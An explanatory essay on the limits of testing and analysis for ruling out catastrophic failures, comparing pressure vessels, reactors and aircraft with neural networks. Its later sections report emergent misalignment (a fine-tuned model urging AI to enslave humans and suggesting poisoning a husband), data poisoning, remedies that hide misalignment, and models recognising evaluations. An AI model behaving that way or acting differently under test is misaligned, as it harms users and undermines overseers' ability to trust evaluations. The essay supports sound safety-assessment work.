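# Limited understanding of a technology and confidence in ruling out catastrophic failures

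## What it means to rule out a failure

Ruling out a failure means showing that it cannot happen under stated conditions. People who build or license aircraft, reactors, chemical plants and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to try to rule out catastrophic failures, which are too harmful or irreversible to accept as a way of learning. Trial and error works well enough for smaller failures, because the maker can repair faults that show up in use. But people have to judge whether a catastrophic failure is possible before one happens, based on how the system has behaved so far and how well anyone understands why.

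Take a steel pressure vessel with a relief valve, a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure inside gets too high. Next to it put a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted on examples. Suppose the vessel has gone through 1,000 production runs without bursting, and the network has answered 1,000 test questions without a dangerous answer. The two records are equally good, but an engineer can also calculate what the vessel would do at a pressure nobody has tried. In a thin-walled cylinder,

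stress in the wall = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness

At a pressure of 75 pounds per square inch (psi), a half-inch wall with a radius of 40 inches is under a stress of 6,000 psi. Ordinary structural steel starts to yield at about 36,000 psi, which this wall would reach at a pressure of 450 psi. The valve's opening pressure is just as easy to work out. If a spring pushes with 225 pounds on a disc of three square inches, the valve opens at 75 psi. No such calculation exists for the network, so in general the only way to find out how it will answer question 1,001 is to ask it that question.

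### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The 1,000 clean runs directly establish only that nobody has found a failure. This claim needs only an honest account of what the testers tried and some way of recognising a failure when it occurs. Its value depends entirely on how hard they looked. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that tests of behaviour can confirm that an AI model has a capability, but not that it lacks one.

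A stronger claim is that the failure is rarer than some stated bound, say one in a million uses. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reserve the word "assurance" for justified claims of this kind, and they observe that much successful work on making AI more reliable does not provide assurance because it yields no such bound. The evidence has to include tests drawn from the operational profile (the distribution of situations the system meets in real use), a dependable way of judging each result, and a reason to expect that future use will resemble past use. Even then, tests alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that aviation demands. A bound can also apply to the harm instead of the frequency, as when a blast wall limits the harm a burst pressure vessel can do to people nearby.

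Ruling out a failure is another kind of claim, namely that the failure cannot happen under certain conditions. For the vessel, the claim might be that excess pressure cannot burst it as long as the wall is at least half an inch thick, the valve opens at 75 psi, and the contents never produce gas faster than the open valve can release it. Supporting this claim takes an argument from the mechanism that covers every case within those conditions, including untried ones, and evidence that the conditions hold. More test runs would help show that the conditions hold but would do almost nothing to support the argument from the mechanism.

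Public discussion of AI often confuses these claims. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The developers' evidence was insufficient to exclude this possibility, which is compatible with either a high risk or a negligible one. Their statement can easily be misread as a finding that the models do give such help.

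### A ladder of understanding

How far anyone can get beyond "none found" depends on what they know about the system. It is convenient to think of four levels.

| What people know | On the vessel | Untested cases they can predict |
|---|---|---|
| A record of past behaviour | 1,000 runs without a burst | Repeats of the same run under the same conditions |
| An empirical regularity | Pressure has risen in step with temperature | Cases that lie between the measured ones |
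| A causal model of the parts | Wall stress, spring force, rate of gas production | New combinations and extremes, if the model includes every part that matters |
| A validated theory of the whole operating range | Materials science and reaction chemistry, checked by experiment up to the worst permitted conditions | Every case in the range, and where the range ends |

A record of completed runs can mislead a company that lacks a causal model of its process. T2 Laboratories, a small chemical company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a gasoline additive in batches. On December 19, 2007, its reactor exploded during the 175th batch, killing four people and injuring 32, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). PCI Magazine's *CSB Releases Final Report on T2 Laboratories Explosion* adds that operators had reported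 a cooling problem that day, and that T2 had never recognised the danger of a runaway reaction despite several near misses in earlier production. The record therefore contained hints of the danger, but without a causal model the company had little chance of interpreting them correctly.

Runaway reactions also show why an empirical regularity can be trusted only within the measured range. As a rule of thumb, a chemical reaction's rate doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature, so at 50 °C above normal it is about 32 times as fast. Cooling increases much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the contents and the cooling water. At some temperature the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it, and beyond that point a trend line from ordinary batches no longer predicts what will happen. Neural networks have a comparable problem. Their developers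 know many regularities about test scores, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

The clearest small example of a causal model of part of a network comes from OpenAI. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small networks trained on Python code with most of their connections forced to zero, which makes the remaining ones easier to trace. One network had to predict whether to close a list with one bracket or, for a list inside a list, with two. The researchers found the few components responsible. One part detects opening brackets, another averages that signal over all the text so far, and a third compares the average with a threshold.

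Averaging is a poor way to count, so the researchers could predict errors on inputs they had not yet tried. Ten times as much text leaves a tenth of the signal, so the network should treat a long enough nested list as flat. Stray opening brackets in a comment before the list should have the opposite effect, making a flat list look nested. Both predictions were correct, and the long-list test also caused errors in ordinary, densely connected networks of similar ability. The engineer makes the same kind of prediction with the wall-stress formula, but the explanation here covers only one tiny skill of one tiny network. Gao and colleagues state that fully interpreting the most advanced models with their method will be infeasible.

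Nobody has a validated theory of how neural networks behave over their whole operating range. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that one will come. According to the paper, many researchers assume in the meantime that a network holds its intermediate results as "features" in its internal activity, that successive layers combine these features in "circuits", and that the circuits together carry out procedures people could follow. These are working assumptions, and working assumptions about steel would not be enough to get a vessel licensed.

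However, the top level is less secure than it looks, even for steel. An airliner's cabin is also a pressure vessel, and in 1988 the fuselage of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 failed. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist Downer (2010) uses the accident to challenge the idea that every technological failure results from an error that somebody could, in principle, have foreseen. If Downer is right, engineers can apply a theory with full competence and still be wrong about a case within its supposed range.

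### Why a network's makers cannot explain it

A company can build a neural network without knowing how it works because it designs only part of the network. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a "weight" (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. Developers choose how many units there are, how they connect, which examples to train on and how to measure error, but they do not choose the weights.

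Training sets those. The network produces an output for an example, and the training procedure measures how far the output is from the target. For every weight, the procedure then works out whether a slightly higher value would increase or reduce the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The procedure repeats this for billions of weights over a vast number of examples, and no one decides what any particular weight is for. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that developers are "sort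 of growing" a model.

The developer can print every one of the finished weights, watch each unit while the network runs, and switch units off to see what changes. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. But the developer lacks a description of the network at a useful level. Similarly, someone who had a complete list of the positions of the atoms in the vessel's wall, but had never heard of stress, could not use the list to judge whether the wall would hold. That judgement depends on a concept that sums up what the atoms do together.

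Researchers are still looking for those concepts in networks. Individual units were the obvious candidate, but Barez and colleagues explain that a single unit often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. One leading hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has units by letting them overlap. The same survey points out that two models can give identical answers through entirely different internal processes, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. An evaluator who sees a thousand correct answers can't tell from them which of the two models produced them.

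The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that "the inner workings of models remain poorly understood". By November 2026, when Barez and colleagues published their survey, researchers could extract millions of candidate features from a large model and trace parts of some computations, but the survey concludes that the resulting explanations are often incomplete and hard to scale to complex behaviour. In terms of the ladder, researchers have records and regularities for today's leading models as whole systems, and causal models of scattered pieces.

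### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Gaps in understanding differ in kind, and the nuclear industry has useful terms for them. NUREG-1855, a guidance document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), separates uncertainty due to chance, such as which pump breaks first, from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. It divides uncertainty due to lack of knowledge into three types.

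Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model. Suppose corrosion may have thinned the vessel's wall from 0.50 to 0.45 inches. The stress at 75 psi would then rise from 6,000 to about 6,700 psi, and the pressure at which the steel yields would fall from 450 to 405 psi. Analysts can put a probability distribution on the thickness and carry it through the calculation to see whether the conclusion still holds. In this example it does, because 405 psi is still far above 75 psi.

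Model uncertainty is doubt about what form a model should take, when experts have several defensible ways to represent something and don't agree on which is right. One of the NRC's examples is a crack that grows by a previously unknown mechanism. In the vessel example, the open valve might release gas alone or a froth of gas and liquid, which escapes more slowly. Analysts usually run the calculation both ways and check whether the decision changes.

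Completeness uncertainty is doubt about what the model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate, as when an analyst ignores earthquakes, and the analyst can use a worst-case calculation to check whether they matter. Other omissions are unknown to the analyst, so their effects can't be calculated. The NRC addresses these with other methods, such as safety margins, which are deliberate gaps between the expected limit of safe operation and the allowed limit.

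A caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had an omission of this last sort. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) reconstructs the explosion there on November 12, 2024, during a batch of a product that the plant made routinely. The reactor had an ordinary vent and a separate emergency relief system set to open at 75 psi. The vent valve stuck shut. Heat and pressure built up, and the sugar in the mixture began to decompose faster, which released more heat and carbon dioxide. The emergency system opened but was too small, and instruments recorded 237 psi before the vessel burst, killing two employees and seriously injuring three others. The relief system would have had to be four times larger to prevent the rupture.

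The theory of springs and steel was sound here, but the condition about how fast the contents could produce gas failed because the plant's staff did not know that the sugar could react in this way. Yet in 2012 the plant's staff had learned about the reactivity of another of its products, and CSB finds that the plant later lost knowledge of the hazards. Whether an omission counts as unknown therefore depends on who is doing the analysis and what knowledge their organisation has kept.

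Uncertainty about a neural network is very different from uncertainty about the vessel. The network's makers can read each weight exactly, so there is hardly any parameter uncertainty in the ordinary sense about the network itself (engineers also call the weights "parameters"). Nearly all the uncertainty is about the form of the explanation and what any explanation leaves out, and analysts have weaker tools for these two kinds than for parameter uncertainty.

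### The safety case

Somebody eventually has to write down the claim, its conditions and the remaining doubts so that others can challenge them. In many industries this is done in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting and use. The developer writes it, a reviewer checks it, and a regulator or board of directors uses it to decide whether to go ahead. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A safety case for the vessel would name the products and temperatures it covers, set a target such as a maximum frequency of bursting, and argue from the valve's capacity and the chemistry of the contents that the vessel meets the target. A reviewer in Louisville could then have asked where the figure for gas production came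 from. The paper also sketches a case for an AI model, with a target of less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The central argument is that the model is not capable enough to do such harm, and much of the evidence comes from tests of what the model can do. A reviewer of that case has to judge how thoroughly the testers searched for that capability, because there is no causal model of the network to check against.

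## How dangerous failures are left out of the analysis

A safety case covers only the failures that somebody has listed. Engineers draw up the list in a hazard analysis, a structured search for circumstances in which a system could cause harm. If they miss a failure mode, nobody will design a protection against it or test for it, and a reviewer will see no sign in the finished case that it is missing.

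*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how analysts search for hazards in a system such as an autopilot. They start from a description of the environment (the aeroplane, the weather, the pilots, the sensors and how often they fail) and of what the autopilot should do in it. From this they list hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command. Engineers then write safety requirements and check that these eliminate or reduce every hazard. Analysts and engineers repeat this process several times because protections introduce hazards of their own, as when a fire-suppression system fails.

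A safety analysis can miss a dangerous failure because its description of the environment lacks something real or because the analysts overlook a combination of events. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the failures behind modern aircraft accidents all go back to the safety requirements, and often to the hazard analysis behind them, rather than to a failure to build what was required. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice because nobody had dealt properly with what its MCAS flight-control software would do if a single sensor gave a false reading.

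### Three methods applied to one reactor

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, described an accident at a small plant. The accident is a good test of the main methods. A computer controlled a chemical reactor through two valves. One let in catalyst, which speeds up the reaction, and the other let in cooling water, which carries away the heat. The reactor also had a relief valve.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design piece by piece and applies a set of guidewords to each flow or signal. Bloomfield and Rushby give "late", "wrong" and "absent" as examples. For the computer's command to open the cooling valve, the team might write:

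| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Water arrives after the reaction has sped up | Slow thermometer | Cooling may never catch up | Alarm on fast temperature rise |
| Wrong | The valve opens a quarter of the way | Faulty calibration | Heat builds up gradually | Second thermometer |
| Absent | No water arrives | Pump failure or stuck valve | Runaway reaction | Relief valve |

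The guidewords only prompt questions, and the answers depend on what the team knows. A team at the Louisville plant could have asked about excess heat and still missed the danger, because its members did not know that the sugar would decompose. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may need more guidewords, such as "is a lie" or "is biased", but somebody has to think of a type of error before it can become a guideword.

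A fault tree works backwards from one bad outcome. Suppose the outcome is that the vessel bursts. This requires the reaction to overheat *and* the relief valve to stay shut. Overheating requires a pump failure *or* a stuck cooling valve *or* a computer fault. If these three happen 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 times a year, and the relief valve fails on one demand in 100, then

frequency of bursting = (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01) × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year

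or once in 2,000 years. The multiplication assumes that the relief valve fails independently of whatever caused the overheating. Now suppose that sticky residue from the product can jam the cooling valve and the relief valve together, and does so once in 1,000 years. This is a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause disables several supposedly independent protections. It adds 0.001 per year and triples the total to 0.0015. If the analysts have never heard of the residue, they draw no branch for it, and their arithmetic treats it as impossible.

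Neither method is well suited to the accident at Kletz's plant. The programmers had been told that if any fault signal came in, the computer should leave all the valves as they were and sound an alarm. The computer had just added catalyst and was starting to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it held both valves where they were. With too little water, the reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air. The computer and the valves had all worked as specified, so a fault tree that included only broken parts would have had no branch for this accident.

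Analysts can look for accidents of this kind with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They draw a diagram of what controls what and the feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller omits it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon. They then look for reasons why a controller that is working properly might do any of these things. For this reactor, asking what could stop the increase in cooling too soon leads fairly directly to the rule about holding the valves.

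Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to an AI system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to a face recognition system used in criminal justice. In both cases they found previously unrecognised hazards involving the people and organisations around the software. However, STPA analysts still have to decide what to include in the diagram, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that drawing the boundary too narrowly is a common cause of failure in complex systems.

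### A missing physical process: Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the online Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* records that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, reaching islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died.

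The usual explanation concerns the lithium in the fuel. Lithium-6 captures a neutron and splits into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very readily. The designers supposedly treated the other kind, lithium-7, as inert. But a fast neutron can break it up as well:

lithium-7 + fast neutron → tritium + helium-4 + slower neutron

On this account, the extra tritium caused more fusion and therefore the much larger explosion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Bravo as its example of an inadequate model, as opposed to a wrong theory or a calculation error.

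*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) confirms that the designers treated lithium-7 very crudely. The first paper to report that neutrons produce tritium from lithium-7 appeared in the month of the test, although physicists already knew enough about the nucleus to expect it. That first paper put the likelihood of one possible route for the reaction at 50 millibarns (a measure of how large a target the nucleus presents to a neutron). By July, Los Alamos had an estimate of 325 millibarns for the whole reaction, close to the modern value of 302.

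Yet Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, conclude that the usual explanation is false. Modern calculations there show that lithium-7 contributed little to Bravo's yield, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got similar results with its own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations had other weaknesses, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

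So the designers did omit a real process, but that omission probably did not cause the accident. Histories and some of the laboratory's own documents still blamed it for decades. After an accident, a known gap in the analysis is a convincing explanation, and correcting it can leave the actual error in place.

The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists yield ranges predicted before Bravo for five of the six devices that the United States exploded in the series. Four of the yields fell outside their ranges, three above and one below. After Bravo the designers widened the ranges, for example from 1.5–7 megatons to 1.5–15 for the next test, which yielded 11. The wider ranges contained four of the five later yields. The designers could make this improvement without knowing what their model lacked. Evacuating the nearby islands before Bravo, which nobody did, would likewise have protected the islanders whatever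 the reason for the error.

### A missing interaction: Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Meanwhile the water level rose in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, even though the reactor was losing water. The operators' training had warned them strongly against letting that tank fill, so they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

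The stuck valve was an ordinary fault, and the light and the training rule each made some sense on their own. The sociologist Charles Perrow based his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) on the accident. Perrow argued that some systems have "interactive complexity", meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Some also have "tight coupling", meaning that events follow one another too quickly or rigidly for anyone to step in. In a system with both, small faults will eventually combine into an accident. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

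An analysis can plausibly miss a dangerous combination of failures because there are so many combinations. A plant with 1,000 parts, each of which can fail in one way, has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible groups of three. Analysts can dismiss most of these quickly, but they cannot study them all, and these counts don't include differences in when the parts fail or how people respond.

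An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had already identified the combination of failures that mattered at Three Mile Island. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same company. The operators there also cut back the emergency pumps, but they noticed the open valve in time. The engineer then urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Better use of existing analysis could have prevented this accident, even if Perrow's claim about complex systems is right in general.

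### Missing knowledge: Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing's engineers had expected that the skin might crack, and had fitted metal strips inside it to redirect a growing crack so that a small flap would open and let the cabin air out gradually. They had tested the idea by driving blades into a pressurised section of fuselage.

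The test section was new, whereas the Aloha aircraft had made almost 90,000 flights. The glue between its overlapping skin panels had failed, which put more of the load on the rivets. Small cracks grew from many neighbouring rivet holes, joined up, and ran past the strips that should have stopped them.

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", an accident that happens because engineers had good reasons for a belief that turned out to be false. A test can reproduce only the features of real use that engineers think matter. In this case, they chose those features using the same understanding of metal fatigue that they relied on in the design, so the blade test was unlikely to expose the error.

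Official investigators put more weight on the airline's maintenance programme, which had failed to detect the damage. Boeing and the US aviation regulator had also warned airlines about these joints before the accident. A better inspection might well have saved this aircraft. Downer's argument is more convincing about the design, because the engineers had not understood how numerous small cracks could act together to stop the strips from working.

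| | Normal accident (Perrow) | Epistemic accident (Downer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An unexpected combination of ordinary faults | A reasonable belief that is false |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Novel systems with little experience in use |
| Chance of a repeat | Low for the exact combination | High until engineers correct the belief |
| Value of more analysis beforehand | Finds some combinations, never all | Small if it rests on the same belief |

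Perrow and Downer both think that some accidents will escape any analysis, but they draw different practical conclusions. Perrow argues that extra safeguards can make a system less safe, because they add parts and therefore interactions. He prefers to simplify the system or loosen its coupling, and thinks society should abandon nuclear power altogether. Downer puts more hope in experience. Engineers can apply what they learn from an epistemic accident to every similar system, so they can make a technology safer by changing designs slowly and investigating failures thoroughly. This has worked well for airliners, but it is little help where the first failure would be catastrophic.

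### A surprise in AI: emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a non-profit research organisation, and colleagues reported an unexpected failure in language models they had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a small set of examples for a particular job. The examples were 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The main model was GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT.

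GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband give him muffins containing antifreeze. The researchers named the effect "emergent misalignment". The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected group of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger group, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

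In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) attribute the gap between the two rates to the choice of questions. The researchers had picked the eight questions behind the higher figure after seeing interesting answers to them, but had fixed the larger set of 48 in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how common the effect was.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports two comparisons that narrow down the cause of the misalignment. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment, and neither did a model trained on the insecure answers when the users in the examples had asked for flawed code for teaching purposes. The insecure code alone therefore does not explain the misalignment.

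The researchers found this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the respondents rated the real ones highly surprising. This is weaker evidence than forecasts made before the experiment, but it makes it hard to say that experts had expected the effect. A HAZOP team looking at a coding model would have asked what happens if the code is wrong and listed security flaws, but it would have had little reason to ask about the model's marital advice.

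The case looks more like Downer's kind of accident than Perrow's, because researchers had assumed that narrow training would have mostly narrow effects, and people found the same failure in other models once they knew to look for it.

Later research explains part of emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many candidate features, and found several that correspond to misaligned characters. Strengthening a "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*,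 Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models and linked them to web documents about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions drew more malicious answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning advice into code, roughly halved the effect even though the content stayed the same. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a persona feature could produce the malicious answers while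 distance determines which questions trigger it.

Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models, both very large. It usually appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs they could avoid it by stopping early while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that some reported effects partly reflect quirks of the datasets and tests. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem, leaving a model that behaves well on standard questions and badly when a prompt resembles its training material. A good test result after such a remedy is therefore difficult to interpret.

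Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested how well forecasters could predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a named failure mode, such as deception. They scored forecasters on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the cases. Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly, and a purpose-built system reached 0.80. This is progress in predicting a failure that had surprised the experts. But every question named one of 16 failure modes that the researchers had chosen, so a good score is little evidence that anyone could foresee a failure missing from the list.

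Checking the training data piece by piece may not fill the gap either. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, meaning examples that can plant an unwanted behaviour. Data that has little effect by itself can become harmful when combined with clean data. As with the reactor's valve rule and its oil alarm, a reviewer could approve each part separately and miss their combined effect.

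## What testing can show, and what knowledge of the design adds

Testing can catch failures that are missing from the hazard analysis, because testers only have to run the system on realistic cases and recognise a bad result. If they see none, they can still work out how often the system might fail.

Suppose the system fails with the same unknown probability p each time someone uses it, and that the tests are independent, so that passing one makes passing the next neither more nor less likely. Then

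chance of passing n tests in a row = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.003, the chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row is about 5%, and a system with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all. Statisticians therefore treat 0.003 as the upper limit that 1,000 clean tests support with 95% confidence. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a simple rule for any large number of tests:

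95% upper limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. One failure in the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n.

By this rule, the pressure vessel and the neural network with 1,000 clean runs each might still fail up to three times in every 1,000 uses. A developer who runs a million clean tests lowers the limit to three in a million. But if people use the system a billion times a day, that allows 3,000 failures a day, and the developer would need three billion clean tests to lower the limit to one a day. Other methods estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in tests, but they rely on more than counting test results.

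The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. US roads have about one death per 100 million miles driven. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. (The rule gives this figure for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

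The 95% here describes the testing procedure. If the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one in 20 rounds of n tests would produce no failures. This is different from a 95% probability that this particular system fails less often than the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is a judgement, made before the tests, of how likely each possible failure rate is. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the test results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that the two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on both.

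### One failure in a billion hours

With a prior, an assessor can also predict how the system will do in future. The uniform prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of passing n tests is 1 ÷ (n + 1), and the chance of passing n + m tests is 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). For a system that has already passed n, this means

chance that the next m are clean = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

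If a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is only just over a half. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point about software in their 1993 paper *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

This limit on testing is a serious problem for aviation. American regulators require that catastrophic failures be "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes" of one type. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the requirement amounts to no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even odds that the next billion hours will be free of catastrophic failure, the manufacturer would first have to test for a billion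 hours without one, which would take around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 95% confidence in meeting the target would take three times as long.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that ten copies of a system that just met this target, running continuously, would take 114,155 years on average to produce one failure.

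They also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but failures would by then be so rare that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

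Testing is much more useful for systems that are rarely used. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day in service, and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 16 months. Some emergency protection systems come close to this, since they may face only a hundred emergencies in their lifetime, whereas a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second.

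### How AI breaks the assumptions

A developer can run millions of tests on a language model fairly quickly, so the number of tests needed is less of an obstacle than it is for an aircraft. The assumptions behind the arithmetic are a bigger problem.

The tests have to be a random sample from the operational profile. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that testers need to know how often each situation arises and reproduce those frequencies accurately, so using the system "randomly" is not enough. The developer of a general-purpose AI model doesn't know these frequencies before release. Other companies build the model into products the developer has never seen, people find imaginative uses for it, and some users deliberately search for requests that make it misbehave. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of a type that always makes the model fail, and the testers happened to leave that type out. A million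 tests without a failure would seem to show a failure rate of at most three in a million, but the real rate would be at least 100 in a million.

Tests can just as easily fail to be independent. If the developer generates a million questions by making small changes to 1,000 templates, and the model passes or fails all versions of a template together, the million questions amount to only 1,000 tests. The limit is then three in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a very long clean record can eventually even reduce an assessor's confidence in a bound, if the assessor allows for results that come in streaks and takes the most pessimistic view consistent with what they know. This is because the record might come from a system slightly worse than the bound, whose successes cluster together.

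Somebody also has to judge each result correctly. Anyone can see that a pressure vessel has burst, but even an expert may miss a subtle security flaw in 1,000 lines of code. If the judge overlooks half of all failures at random, the limit doubles to about 6 ÷ n. If the judge never notices one kind of failure, no number of tests can put a limit on the probability of that kind.

Finally, past results are a guide to future failures only if the system and the conditions of its use stay similar. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that the usual statistical models of self-driving cars assume a constant failure rate, which may not hold after a software update or a change in the surroundings. Language models are also updated often, and people's uses of them change. Strictly speaking, the count of trials without a failure has to restart after each update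 unless the developer can show that the update did not make the model more dangerous.

Language models can also behave differently during a test because they recognise it as one. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, but engineers had programmed them to do so. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

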